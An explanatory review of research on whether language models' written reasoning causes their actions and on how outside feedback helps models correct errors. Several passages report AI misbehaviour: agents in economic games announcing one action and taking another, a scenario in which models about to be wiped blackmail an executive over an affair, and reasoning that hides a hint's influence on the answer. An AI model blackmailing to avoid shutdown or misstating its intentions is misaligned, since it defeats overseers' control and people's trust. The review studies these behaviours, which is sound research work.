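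The fourth account predicts this result for public announcements. But the private plans, which no other player would read, usually matched the actions. If models generally made statements only for an audience, the private plans should have matched the actions no more often than the announcements did. The account therefore works better for statements with an audience than for everything a model writes. Private plans fit the third account, on which models act on their conclusions. The match doesn't prove that the plan caused the action, though, since the higher payoff of the expensive meal could have produced both.

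The setup also encouraged agents to plan one thing and announce another. The researchers told them to maximize their outcome, and the planning prompt asked separately what they would do and what they would say in public. When the two answers conflicted, the agents didn't always follow the plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 followed its announcement in about 93% of these cases. But agents read the others' announcements before acting, so it may have changed its plan for reasons unrelated to its own promise.

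An announcement can affect what the listener does even if the speaker doesn't act on it. In mixed groups, Llama behaved as if it trusted what others announced. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. But two Llama agents dining with three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents did, so the pattern isn't stable.

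Some models kept their word, so announcements are not always empty. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link game, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. Keeping its promises was easy because doing so also served Claude's interests. If everyone announces 5 and follows through, each player earns 5, and a player who drops to 4 earns only 4.

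Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. They did this by changing what they announced while still ordering the expensive meal. Their average earnings stayed at about 2.00, which is what everyone gets when the whole table orders that meal. A model's record of keeping promises can therefore improve because it starts promising what it was going to do anyway.

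The results from the Public Goods game are more impressive. Each of five players has five tokens and can put some into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among them. A player gets back only 0.3 of each token they contribute, so they earn the most in any single round by contributing nothing. In the first round, the Claude agents broke all their announcements and contributed nothing. By the tenth they broke only 8%, and their average earnings of 6.07 imply that they were contributing about two tokens each. They were mostly keeping their word even though it lowered their own earnings in that round. The other players could see each broken announcement and scored one another for trustworthiness, so keeping a promise may have raised a player's earnings over the whole game. Because Claude announced its contribution in every round, we can't tell whether it would have contributed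 as much without the announcement.

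## Whether text written before an action causes it

In the economic games, agents' private plans usually matched their moves, but the payoffs could have produced both. The same doubt arises whenever a model writes something and then acts accordingly. The model may have already chosen the action, with the text only giving a reason for it. Researchers test this by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes too.

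### Four tests

Two of the tests, cutting the reasoning short and altering it, come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question.

One test cuts the reasoning short by deleting everything after a given sentence and making the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as it did after the full reasoning, it didn't need the deleted part to reach that answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. One weakness of the test is that demanding an immediate answer is itself an intervention, because the model might otherwise have changed its answer.

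To alter the chatbot's reasoning, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the chatbot continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the chatbot calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option. A changed answer is good evidence that the chatbot used the altered sentence, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the chatbot may have ignored its reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

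A model can also depend on its reasoning without gaining much from it. On questions from a logic exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet cutting or altering it changed more answers than on any other task except algebra.

Transplanting means taking the reasoning a model wrote in one situation and pasting it into another, where a different action is right. If the model acts on the pasted text, the text has influenced the action more than the facts of the new situation have. But the model would probably never have written that text in the new situation, so a transplant shows that reasoning can change an action but may overstate how much it usually does.

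Resampling avoids this problem by comparing the model's own continuations with and without a sentence's content. It takes a lot of compute, often a hundred continuations for each sentence, and it works only if the model sometimes leaves the content out.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies several of these tests to an agent that runs on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid written out as text, where it must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid but none of its earlier moves or reasoning. It reasons and then chooses left, right, up or down.

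To separate mistaken beliefs from failures to act on correct ones, the researchers estimated what the agent believed and what it wanted. Probes on the model's activations gave a probability for each possible state, meaning the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers then gave every state a value, chosen so that the values predicted the agent's own moves as well as possible. The regret of a move is the value it loses, averaged over the believed states, compared with the best move in each state. It splits exactly into two parts:

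regret = *R* + *I*

*R* = value of the best single move under the belief − value of the chosen move

*I* = value if the agent could learn the true state before choosing − value of the best single move under the belief

*R* is the belief-action gap, and *I* is the value of perfect information about the state. In the paper's worked example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that first learned the true state would average 5.34. *R* is therefore 1.48, a loss the agent could have avoided with the information it had. *I* is 1.39, and the regret is the sum of the two, 2.87.

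The researchers compared moves that the model made without reasoning with those it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves were more consistent with the beliefs decoded by the probes, but those beliefs were less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The paper interprets this to mean that reasoning helps the agent use the information it has, rather than making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

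The fall in *R* is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When a belief is spread over many positions, no single move is clearly best, so a less certain belief shifts regret from *R* to *I* even if the agent's choices don't improve. On the states new to the probes, total regret barely fell, from 0.700 to 0.670. The estimated values also reflected the agent's preferences poorly. They predicted 29.2% of its moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves.

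The gap is plainer in three decisions where the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered that a wall lay in that direction. They picked these cases from the agent's failures, and their separate query may have prompted the model to check a square it hadn't considered when it moved. The same difficulty applies to the NetHack players that knew about rotten food.

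The agent's preferred move also changed without any visible change in its knowledge of its situation. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and asked it six questions about its surroundings and possessions. Its preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

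### Swapping the agent's reasoning

For the transplant test, the researchers paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They cut the transplanted reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced the model to choose a move. Over 396 pairs, the model gave the transplanted reasoning's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and gave its original move on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning hardly helped, producing the intended move in 1.0% of cases.

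A tenth of the reasoning was surprisingly effective. In ordinary runs, the agent's eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth. The transplanted reasoning may have come from decisions that were unusually clear from the start.

In another test, the researchers added one sentence in which the model appears to double-check the grid and then names its second-ranked move as correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the agent went on to make a different move.

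| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the insertion | Choice switches to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the content of the inserted text. But the researchers forced the choice immediately after the insertion. In an ordinary run, the model could have rechecked the grid and rejected the suggestion.

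Editing the activations had far less effect than editing the text. The researchers targeted the last twelve tokens of reasoning, where they could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. Replacing the full activations for those tokens with ones from a different decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers don't conclude that the information there is unused, because the edits may have been too crude.

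In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent issues commands in a small simulated file system. It has to archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background job switches a file's lock and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent has to work out which files are currently locked from the history, all of which stays in its context.

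Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it wrote for that version, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the outcome in at most two pairs. Changing only the sentences about the lock in the reasoning changed the move in one pair. The action therefore seems to depend on the plan the model reaches, and much less on the facts it cites for that plan. Swapping the reasoning had little effect on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, in histories where the lock had changed partway through.

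The reasoning in this task did more than supply the facts. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% when it wrote its own reasoning. A correct table of every file's lock, given just before the command, lowered the rate only to 32%. Replacing the reasoning with an equally long row of dots didn't help, and Lanham and colleagues had found the same on their questions, so extra computing time can't explain the benefit. Under the knowing-doing account, the table should fall short, because the model has the right information but needs the reasoning to turn it into a command.

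### A robot with the wrong object in mind

Text can also redirect physical movement, at least in simulation. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested a model that controls a robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a few sentences about the scene and the next step, and produces ten small movements. Then it receives a new image and writes new reasoning. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In each condition, they ran 600 attempts across ten tabletop tasks and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

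| Instruction | Reasoning | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, supplying correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all ten tasks. This shows that the robot's movements depend on the reasoning, but the size of the gain is less surprising because the transplanted reasoning was the only input that still named the right goal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate, but it remained 38 points below that rate.

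The second row is closer to the case of an agent whose reasoning goes wrong while its instructions are clear. The robot's score fell by about 21 points, but it still completed three quarters of the tasks, so it followed the instruction over the reasoning more often than not. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene makes it clearer what the robot should do, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered its score by only 3 to 6 points.

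Trinh and colleagues inserted the altered reasoning by a slightly different route than the model normally uses, and they didn't measure how that difference alone affects success. They also scored only the original task, so the success rates don't distinguish episodes where the robot went for the wrong object from those where it fumbled. They inspected five episodes, of which two failed, and in both failures the robot acted on the object named in the altered text.

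### Text written after the answer has settled

In the experiments described so far, changing the reasoning changed the action. Other studies leave the reasoning unedited and look for the settling point, the place after which the preferred answer or action stops changing. They cut the reasoning off at many places and force an answer at each.

In the grid world, the agent's preferred move settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before then it changed six times on average, so most of these decisions weren't fixed from the start. Where the researchers could identify a sentence announcing the model's choice, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, or several paragraphs.

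Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found something similar in three open models working on math, logic and science problems. They define the settling point as the sentence that produces the largest jump in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so one sentence often accounted for most of the increase. On average, the settling point fell nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models still wrote many sentences of doubt and rechecking after that point.

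Scalena and colleagues compared the two parts by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems, changing each selected number by up to 5. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the settling point, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The two tests differ in more than which part of the text was corrupted. When the researchers corrupted the early part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no opportunity to catch the error. When they corrupted the late part, the model could still use the intact early calculation. The results are good evidence that the early text matters and that the model doesn't need the late text when the early text is intact. They don't show whether late rechecking could have repaired an early mistake.

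They also dropped every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, and every one where reasoning did little to raise the model's confidence. The remaining problems are ones where reasoning helped, so the sample excludes cases where a model's answer is already determined before it writes anything.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, included those cases and found that the results depended heavily on question difficulty. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, exam questions that mostly require recall, and on GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another model read the text so far. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the beginning, long before the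 text revealed the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

They measure the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises during the reasoning and how fast the reader's does. The difference is near 0 when the text reveals the answer as fast as the model reaches it.

| | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
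| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, the mismatch almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS. The forced answers show the same pattern as the probes, which weakens the usual objection that probes can read information a model doesn't use. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their answers later for the recall questions, presumably because they found those questions harder. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks.

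Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the settling point depends more on the choice of model than on the difficulty of the problem. Their selection of problems may explain the difference, since they dropped questions that a model can answer immediately, which removed many of the easy ones.

Expressions of doubt are some evidence that the model is still deciding. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about recall questions, Boppana and colleagues counted steps where it backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary runs and 2.0% in runs where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. That gap is too small to support their summary's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the model's confidence shifts. They also couldn't establish whether the doubt came before or after the change in confidence. The order varied between the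 two models and the two sets of questions.

### Tool calls that start from a leaning

For agents, the more important choice is often whether to act at all. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC above 90% for both models on both benchmarks. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of decisions could still have changed during the reasoning.

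They then pushed the activations toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the push was toward or away from a call. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the push, it reasoned its way to calling the tool and set the volume to 100.

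The experiment doesn't establish that the model chose first and justified the choice afterwards, although the result looks that way. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it throughout the reasoning and the final action. This may have biased each sentence as the model wrote it, and those sentences may have led to the call. Applying the direction for so long, to a choice with only two options, may also be why it worked so much better than the edits in the grid world.

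Not all models lean toward one decision before they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene. For most of the model's reasoning, a probe predicted the decision barely better than a classifier that saw only the text, but the probe improved sharply near the end. When the model decided without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the prompt almost perfectly.

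### Inserted sentences and the model's own

*Thought Branches* tests whether sentences an experimenter inserts have the same effect as sentences the model writes itself. In its main scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 such runs from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

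Sentences about the model's own survival, which a reader might take for the motive, had almost no effect on whether it committed blackmail. Their content usually disappeared for good after one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, were harder to remove and had more effect. These results come from one invented scenario, and the researchers don't treat them as proof that self-preservation has no influence inside the model.

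They then looked for sentences that would discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Inserting such sentences barely changed the outcome, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in a different run. But when the model produced a sentence with a similar meaning at that point, blackmail fell much more, and for some kinds of sentence it stopped altogether. Since even the model's own sentences had little effect when they came from a different run, a sentence's effect seems to depend on whether it fits the reasoning around it.

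The inserted sentences had a short-lived effect. In the blackmail runs, the lines just after a handwritten sentence showed a change of plan 64.7% of the time, nearly as often as after a resampled one (67.4%). But the final outcome hardly changed, so the models probably returned to their earlier plan.

This explains why the grid-world agent seemed so easy to redirect. The inserted sentence named a specific move, and the agent had to choose immediately. Insertions can overstate the influence of text when the model must act at once, and understate it when the model has several more paragraphs to recover.

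Another experiment in the same paper tested reasoning that leaves out an influence on the answer. The researchers gave a model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and pasted in increasing amounts of the reasoning. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning, and those steps still moved the model toward the hinted answer after the hint was removed. The reasoning was therefore one cause of the answer, even though it didn't fully explain it.

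### An early plan and a late check

Changing what an agent writes can strongly affect what it does, even if the original text makes little difference in an ordinary run. In an invented example, an agent asks before deleting a folder in 95% of runs in which it writes nothing about asking, and in 97% of runs in which it writes "I will ask first." If an experimenter replaces that sentence with "I don't need to ask," the rate drops to 30%. Replacing the sentence changes the rate by 67 percentage points, while leaving it out changes it by 2. Transplants measure the larger effect, and resampling approximates the smaller one. The larger effect matters to a developer worried about someone tampering with an agent's reasoning, and the smaller one to a user who wants to know whether the promise did any good.

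The findings about the settling point are consistent with this. On hard problems, the model relies heavily on the text before that point to reach its answer, and changing that text changes the answer. On easy problems, the model may have its answer from the start, in which case none of the reasoning affects the answer unless somebody alters it.

A plan written early is therefore well placed to influence what follows, particularly if the model is still undecided and the plan names a definite action. But an agent that reasons before every action reaches a new settling point each time. In the file-system task, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. Removing all its earlier reasoning from the context hardly changed the rate with reasoning. The model's latest reasoning mattered far more than its reasoning from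 several steps before. Similarly, in the poker experiment, the move nearly always matched the decision on the line above.

Old text can even do harm when the situation changes. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without new reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were kept and in 10 when they were removed. With the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21. Unlike a note about a lock, a promise to ask before deleting doesn't go out of date, but it probably works best when the agent restates it in its reasoning just before the deletion.

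A self-check written late usually comes after the model has settled on an answer. In a study of board-game play, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), the reasoning as a whole affected the choice of move, but intervening on the concluding paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. *Thought Branches* reports a similar result for a model that screened job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no," it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A closing line such as "I have double-checked this" is also weak evidence that the model was still open to a different conclusion.

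Late checks may still be useful. Researchers identify the settling point in hindsight, as the point after which the answer stops changing, so the text after it can't contain a check that overturned the answer. In the grid world, when the agent's eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of changing again. The inserted sentence that flipped 62.5% of the most confident choices was worded as a late check, and adding "Wait" after a wrong answer often leads a model to correct it. Late checks may change little mainly because they often agree with the answer already reached.

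Scalena and colleagues could test this with a small change to their experiment. They would again corrupt the numbers before the settling point, but then let the model finish its reasoning before answering. If it recovered the right answer much more often than when it had to answer immediately, its late checking would be helping to correct the answer.

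## Whether outside verification turns an admitted error into a corrected one

A model's own late checks mostly agree with the answer it has already reached, but a failing test or a person who knows the answer can contradict that answer. Researchers use such outside checks to distinguish between two of the four accounts. If models leave errors in place because they can't find them, telling a model where it went wrong should be enough for it to fix the error. If models also fail to use information they have, some errors should remain even after a full explanation.

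A model may also accept the criticism and still be unable to do the task, since it can know that a proof fails at step 4 without knowing how to fix that step. A loop that runs until an answer passes also gives the model several tries, some of which will succeed by luck. A fair test therefore compares revising an answer with making the same number of fresh attempts and using the same check to select a correct one.

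### From "wrong" to a full explanation

An outside source can provide as little as a verdict of "wrong", or it can also give the location of the error. A tool result or failing test shows what happened, for example that a function returned 7 where the test expected 8, but the model must work out why. An explanation covers what is wrong and how to fix it. A model given the correct answer could just copy it, so experimenters usually show the answer to whoever writes the feedback but not to the model that revises.

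In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared several of these levels. They took good responses to hard user questions and had a model insert one error in each, such as reversing a condition so that an installation proceeds only for non-administrators. Two models then revised the responses.

| What the model learns | Gemini 3 Flash fixes the error | Qwen3-8B fixes the error |
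|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a request to improve the response | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That a problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that a problem existed removed about a quarter of the errors Gemini would otherwise have left, and a fifth of Qwen's. Full instructions for fixing the errors removed roughly two thirds for both. Qwen still left almost a fifth of the errors in place after reading how to fix them, so finding errors can't be its only difficulty. These figures probably overstate how well both models correct their own errors, because the errors were in another model's text, and Tsui found that models correct others' errors more readily than their own. Every response contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how many good responses the same feedback would make worse.

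### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence that the obstacle to correction is finding the error, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the five kinds, and they almost always agreed. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first wrong step, or correctly said there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

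To test fixing separately, software cut each solution off just before the first wrong step. PaLM 2 then had up to eight tries to write a different step, and it finished the solution from there. For comparison, the software did the same at a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, cut at the error | Wrong answers fixed, cut at random | Right answers spoiled, cut at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
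| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result. The software also deleted the faulty step for PaLM 2, so the model never had to act on being told it had made a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how often the model does better from that point, which is easier than revising a solution that is still in the context.

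Correction could make some right answers wrong, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Using the rates for the swapped-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% rate at which right answers became wrong is a rough estimate, since it comes from three solutions out of 45.

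Later work makes the division between finding and fixing errors less clear. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the error in a student's solution even when they are also given a correct one. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) found that models could partly locate errors in mathematical work but were considerably worse at proposing a useful fix. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only needs to know where an error is to fix it.

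### Search engines and interpreters as critics

Outside an experiment, nobody marks the wrong step in advance. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early correction loop that gets its evidence from tools. To check an answer to a factual question, the model writes a search query, reads an extract from the top result, writes a critique and revises the answer, for up to three rounds. For math problems, the model writes a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it and returns the output or an error message.

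On three sets of factual questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, by 7.7 points. When ChatGPT had to supply the evidence from memory instead of searching for it, the gain was only 2.3 points. The interpreter mattered much less on grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether that output is the correct answer to the question.

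Gou and colleagues also tried revising only the wrong answers, which they identified with the answer key. Accuracy on the math problems then reached 83.9%, doubling the gain. When the answer key was also used on the factual questions, revising from critiques beat choosing the best of several fresh answers by 3.3 exact-match points for ChatGPT and 4.5 for another OpenAI model. The critiques therefore helped more than extra attempts alone.

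### A perfect checker and one with false alarms

The earlier formula for accuracy after revision explains why the answer key helped so much. If a checker triggers revision only on wrong answers, no right answer can be spoiled, and the formula reduces to

accuracy after revision = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*,

where, as before, *a* is the initial accuracy and *f* the share of errors fixed. With 80% right at first and 20% of errors fixed, accuracy rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84. Without a checker, the same fix rate lowered accuracy to 79.2% in the earlier example.

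Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker catches a share *d* of the wrong answers and also rejects a share *q* of the right ones, and the model spoils a share *s* of the right answers it revises after such a false alarm. Then

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *qs*) + (1 − *a*)*df*.

The table applies this to 1,000 questions with *a* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.30. The last row uses the rates at which GPT-4 rejected right and wrong graph colorings in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues.

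| Checker | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 40 | 84.0% |
| Also rejects 10% of right answers | 24 | 40 | 81.6% |
| Also rejects 30% of right answers | 72 | 40 | 76.8% |
| As unreliable as GPT-4 on graph colorings | 230 | 37 | 60.8% |

Revision stops improving accuracy once the checker rejects more than about 17% of correct answers. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, the limit is about 3.5%.

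The assumed value of *s* is realistic for at least one kind of model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. With a fix rate that low, the limit at 80% accuracy falls from 17% to 5%.

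False alarms also happen in software testing, where people tend to trust the checker. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 tasks from two programming benchmarks and found that the tests for 15 of them call a function that the instructions never name. A sound program fails such a test unless the model guesses the name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a faulty test can lead a model further from correct code with each revision. It recommends allowing another attempt only when there is new evidence from outside the model, and doesn't count a critique from a second model call.

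### Ten rounds of feedback from a model with the answer key

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with feedback that was close to the best possible. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, a worked solution where one existed, and all the earlier attempts. It then explained what had gone wrong, and software masked the final answer in its explanation. Three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) worked on nine tasks, with up to ten rounds to use the feedback on each problem. Work on a problem stopped at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

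In the experiment, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds of revision and then leveled off. If every round had fixed 20% of the remaining errors, a model starting at 80% accuracy would have reached almost 98% after ten rounds. On AIME, a high-school math competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, they ended 3% to 8% below it.

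Feedback helped more when it included an explanation. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations and 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%.

The 85.9% is striking because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that only crossed out its rejected answers would get every question right by the fourth attempt. The rejected answers were in Maverick's context and the inference is trivial, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that models can fail to use information they have. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to one or two options. A model might also be relying on its own reasoning over the verdict, and so be acting on a wrong conclusion, as the third account holds.

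To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the problems that the two Claude versions never solved on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model didn't incorporate clear, accurate feedback, and at most 31% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

"Resistance" is too strong a word for some of these failures. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat was the crop that began the Green Revolution. It then gets feedback to look for the crop that came first, with no fact that points to a different one, and answers wheat again. If a model doesn't know a fact, feedback that leaves it out can't help much. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback showed the intermediate products and masked only the final sum, but no model scored above 20%, probably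 because the models are bad at base-16 arithmetic.

Jiang and colleagues looked for simpler explanations and rejected four. Models that were more confident in their first answers, as measured by the probabilities of their words, did not improve less. Improvement also had no consistent relationship with how famous a question's subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, so longer problems weren't always harder to correct. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only 7% went unsolved by all three, although on AIME the figure was 36%. So most of the GPQA failures weren't due to questions that no model could solve with this feedback.

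### Small models that have seen the answer

In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), the model that made the error wrote the feedback. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered math, logic and sports questions. For each wrong answer, the model received its reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that didn't reveal the solution. It then tried the question again with the hint.

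Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average when models received hints. Telling a model that it had been wrong and asking again raised accuracy by 2.45 points. Part of that gain reflects guessing, since a model told that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong can switch to the other answer. Many of the hints were vague or contradicted themselves, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

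The paper treats this as a test of an upper limit. If a model can't repair its reasoning when it has the correct answer, it is unlikely to do so without it. The software also retried only wrong answers, so the model couldn't lose points by changing right ones, as it could when revising unaided.

The argument holds only if the extra steps don't themselves prevent corrections. A model could be bad at writing a hint that helps without giving away the answer and still be able to correct its own solution. On the final attempt, the model was given the question and the hint but not the faulty reasoning, so it could not edit that reasoning. The 4.4 points are also a share of all questions, so for a model that starts at 80% accuracy, they would amount to 22% of its errors. The limit applies only to models like these, since the newer models that Stav and colleagues tested removed about two thirds of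 their errors on logic puzzles without help.

### Why proofs and programs suit the loop

A checker is most useful when it takes little compute, is almost never wrong, and identifies the specific fault. Checkers for formal proofs meet all three conditions. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. Otherwise it returns an error message and shows what remained to be proved where the error occurred. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) says this leaves "no ambiguity of correctness". But the compiler can't check whether the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one the author intended.

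Tests for programs are less complete, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. In games, the rules settle which moves are legal and who won, but a loss may come thirty moves after the mistake that caused it, so losing shows that there was a mistake but gives little help in finding it.

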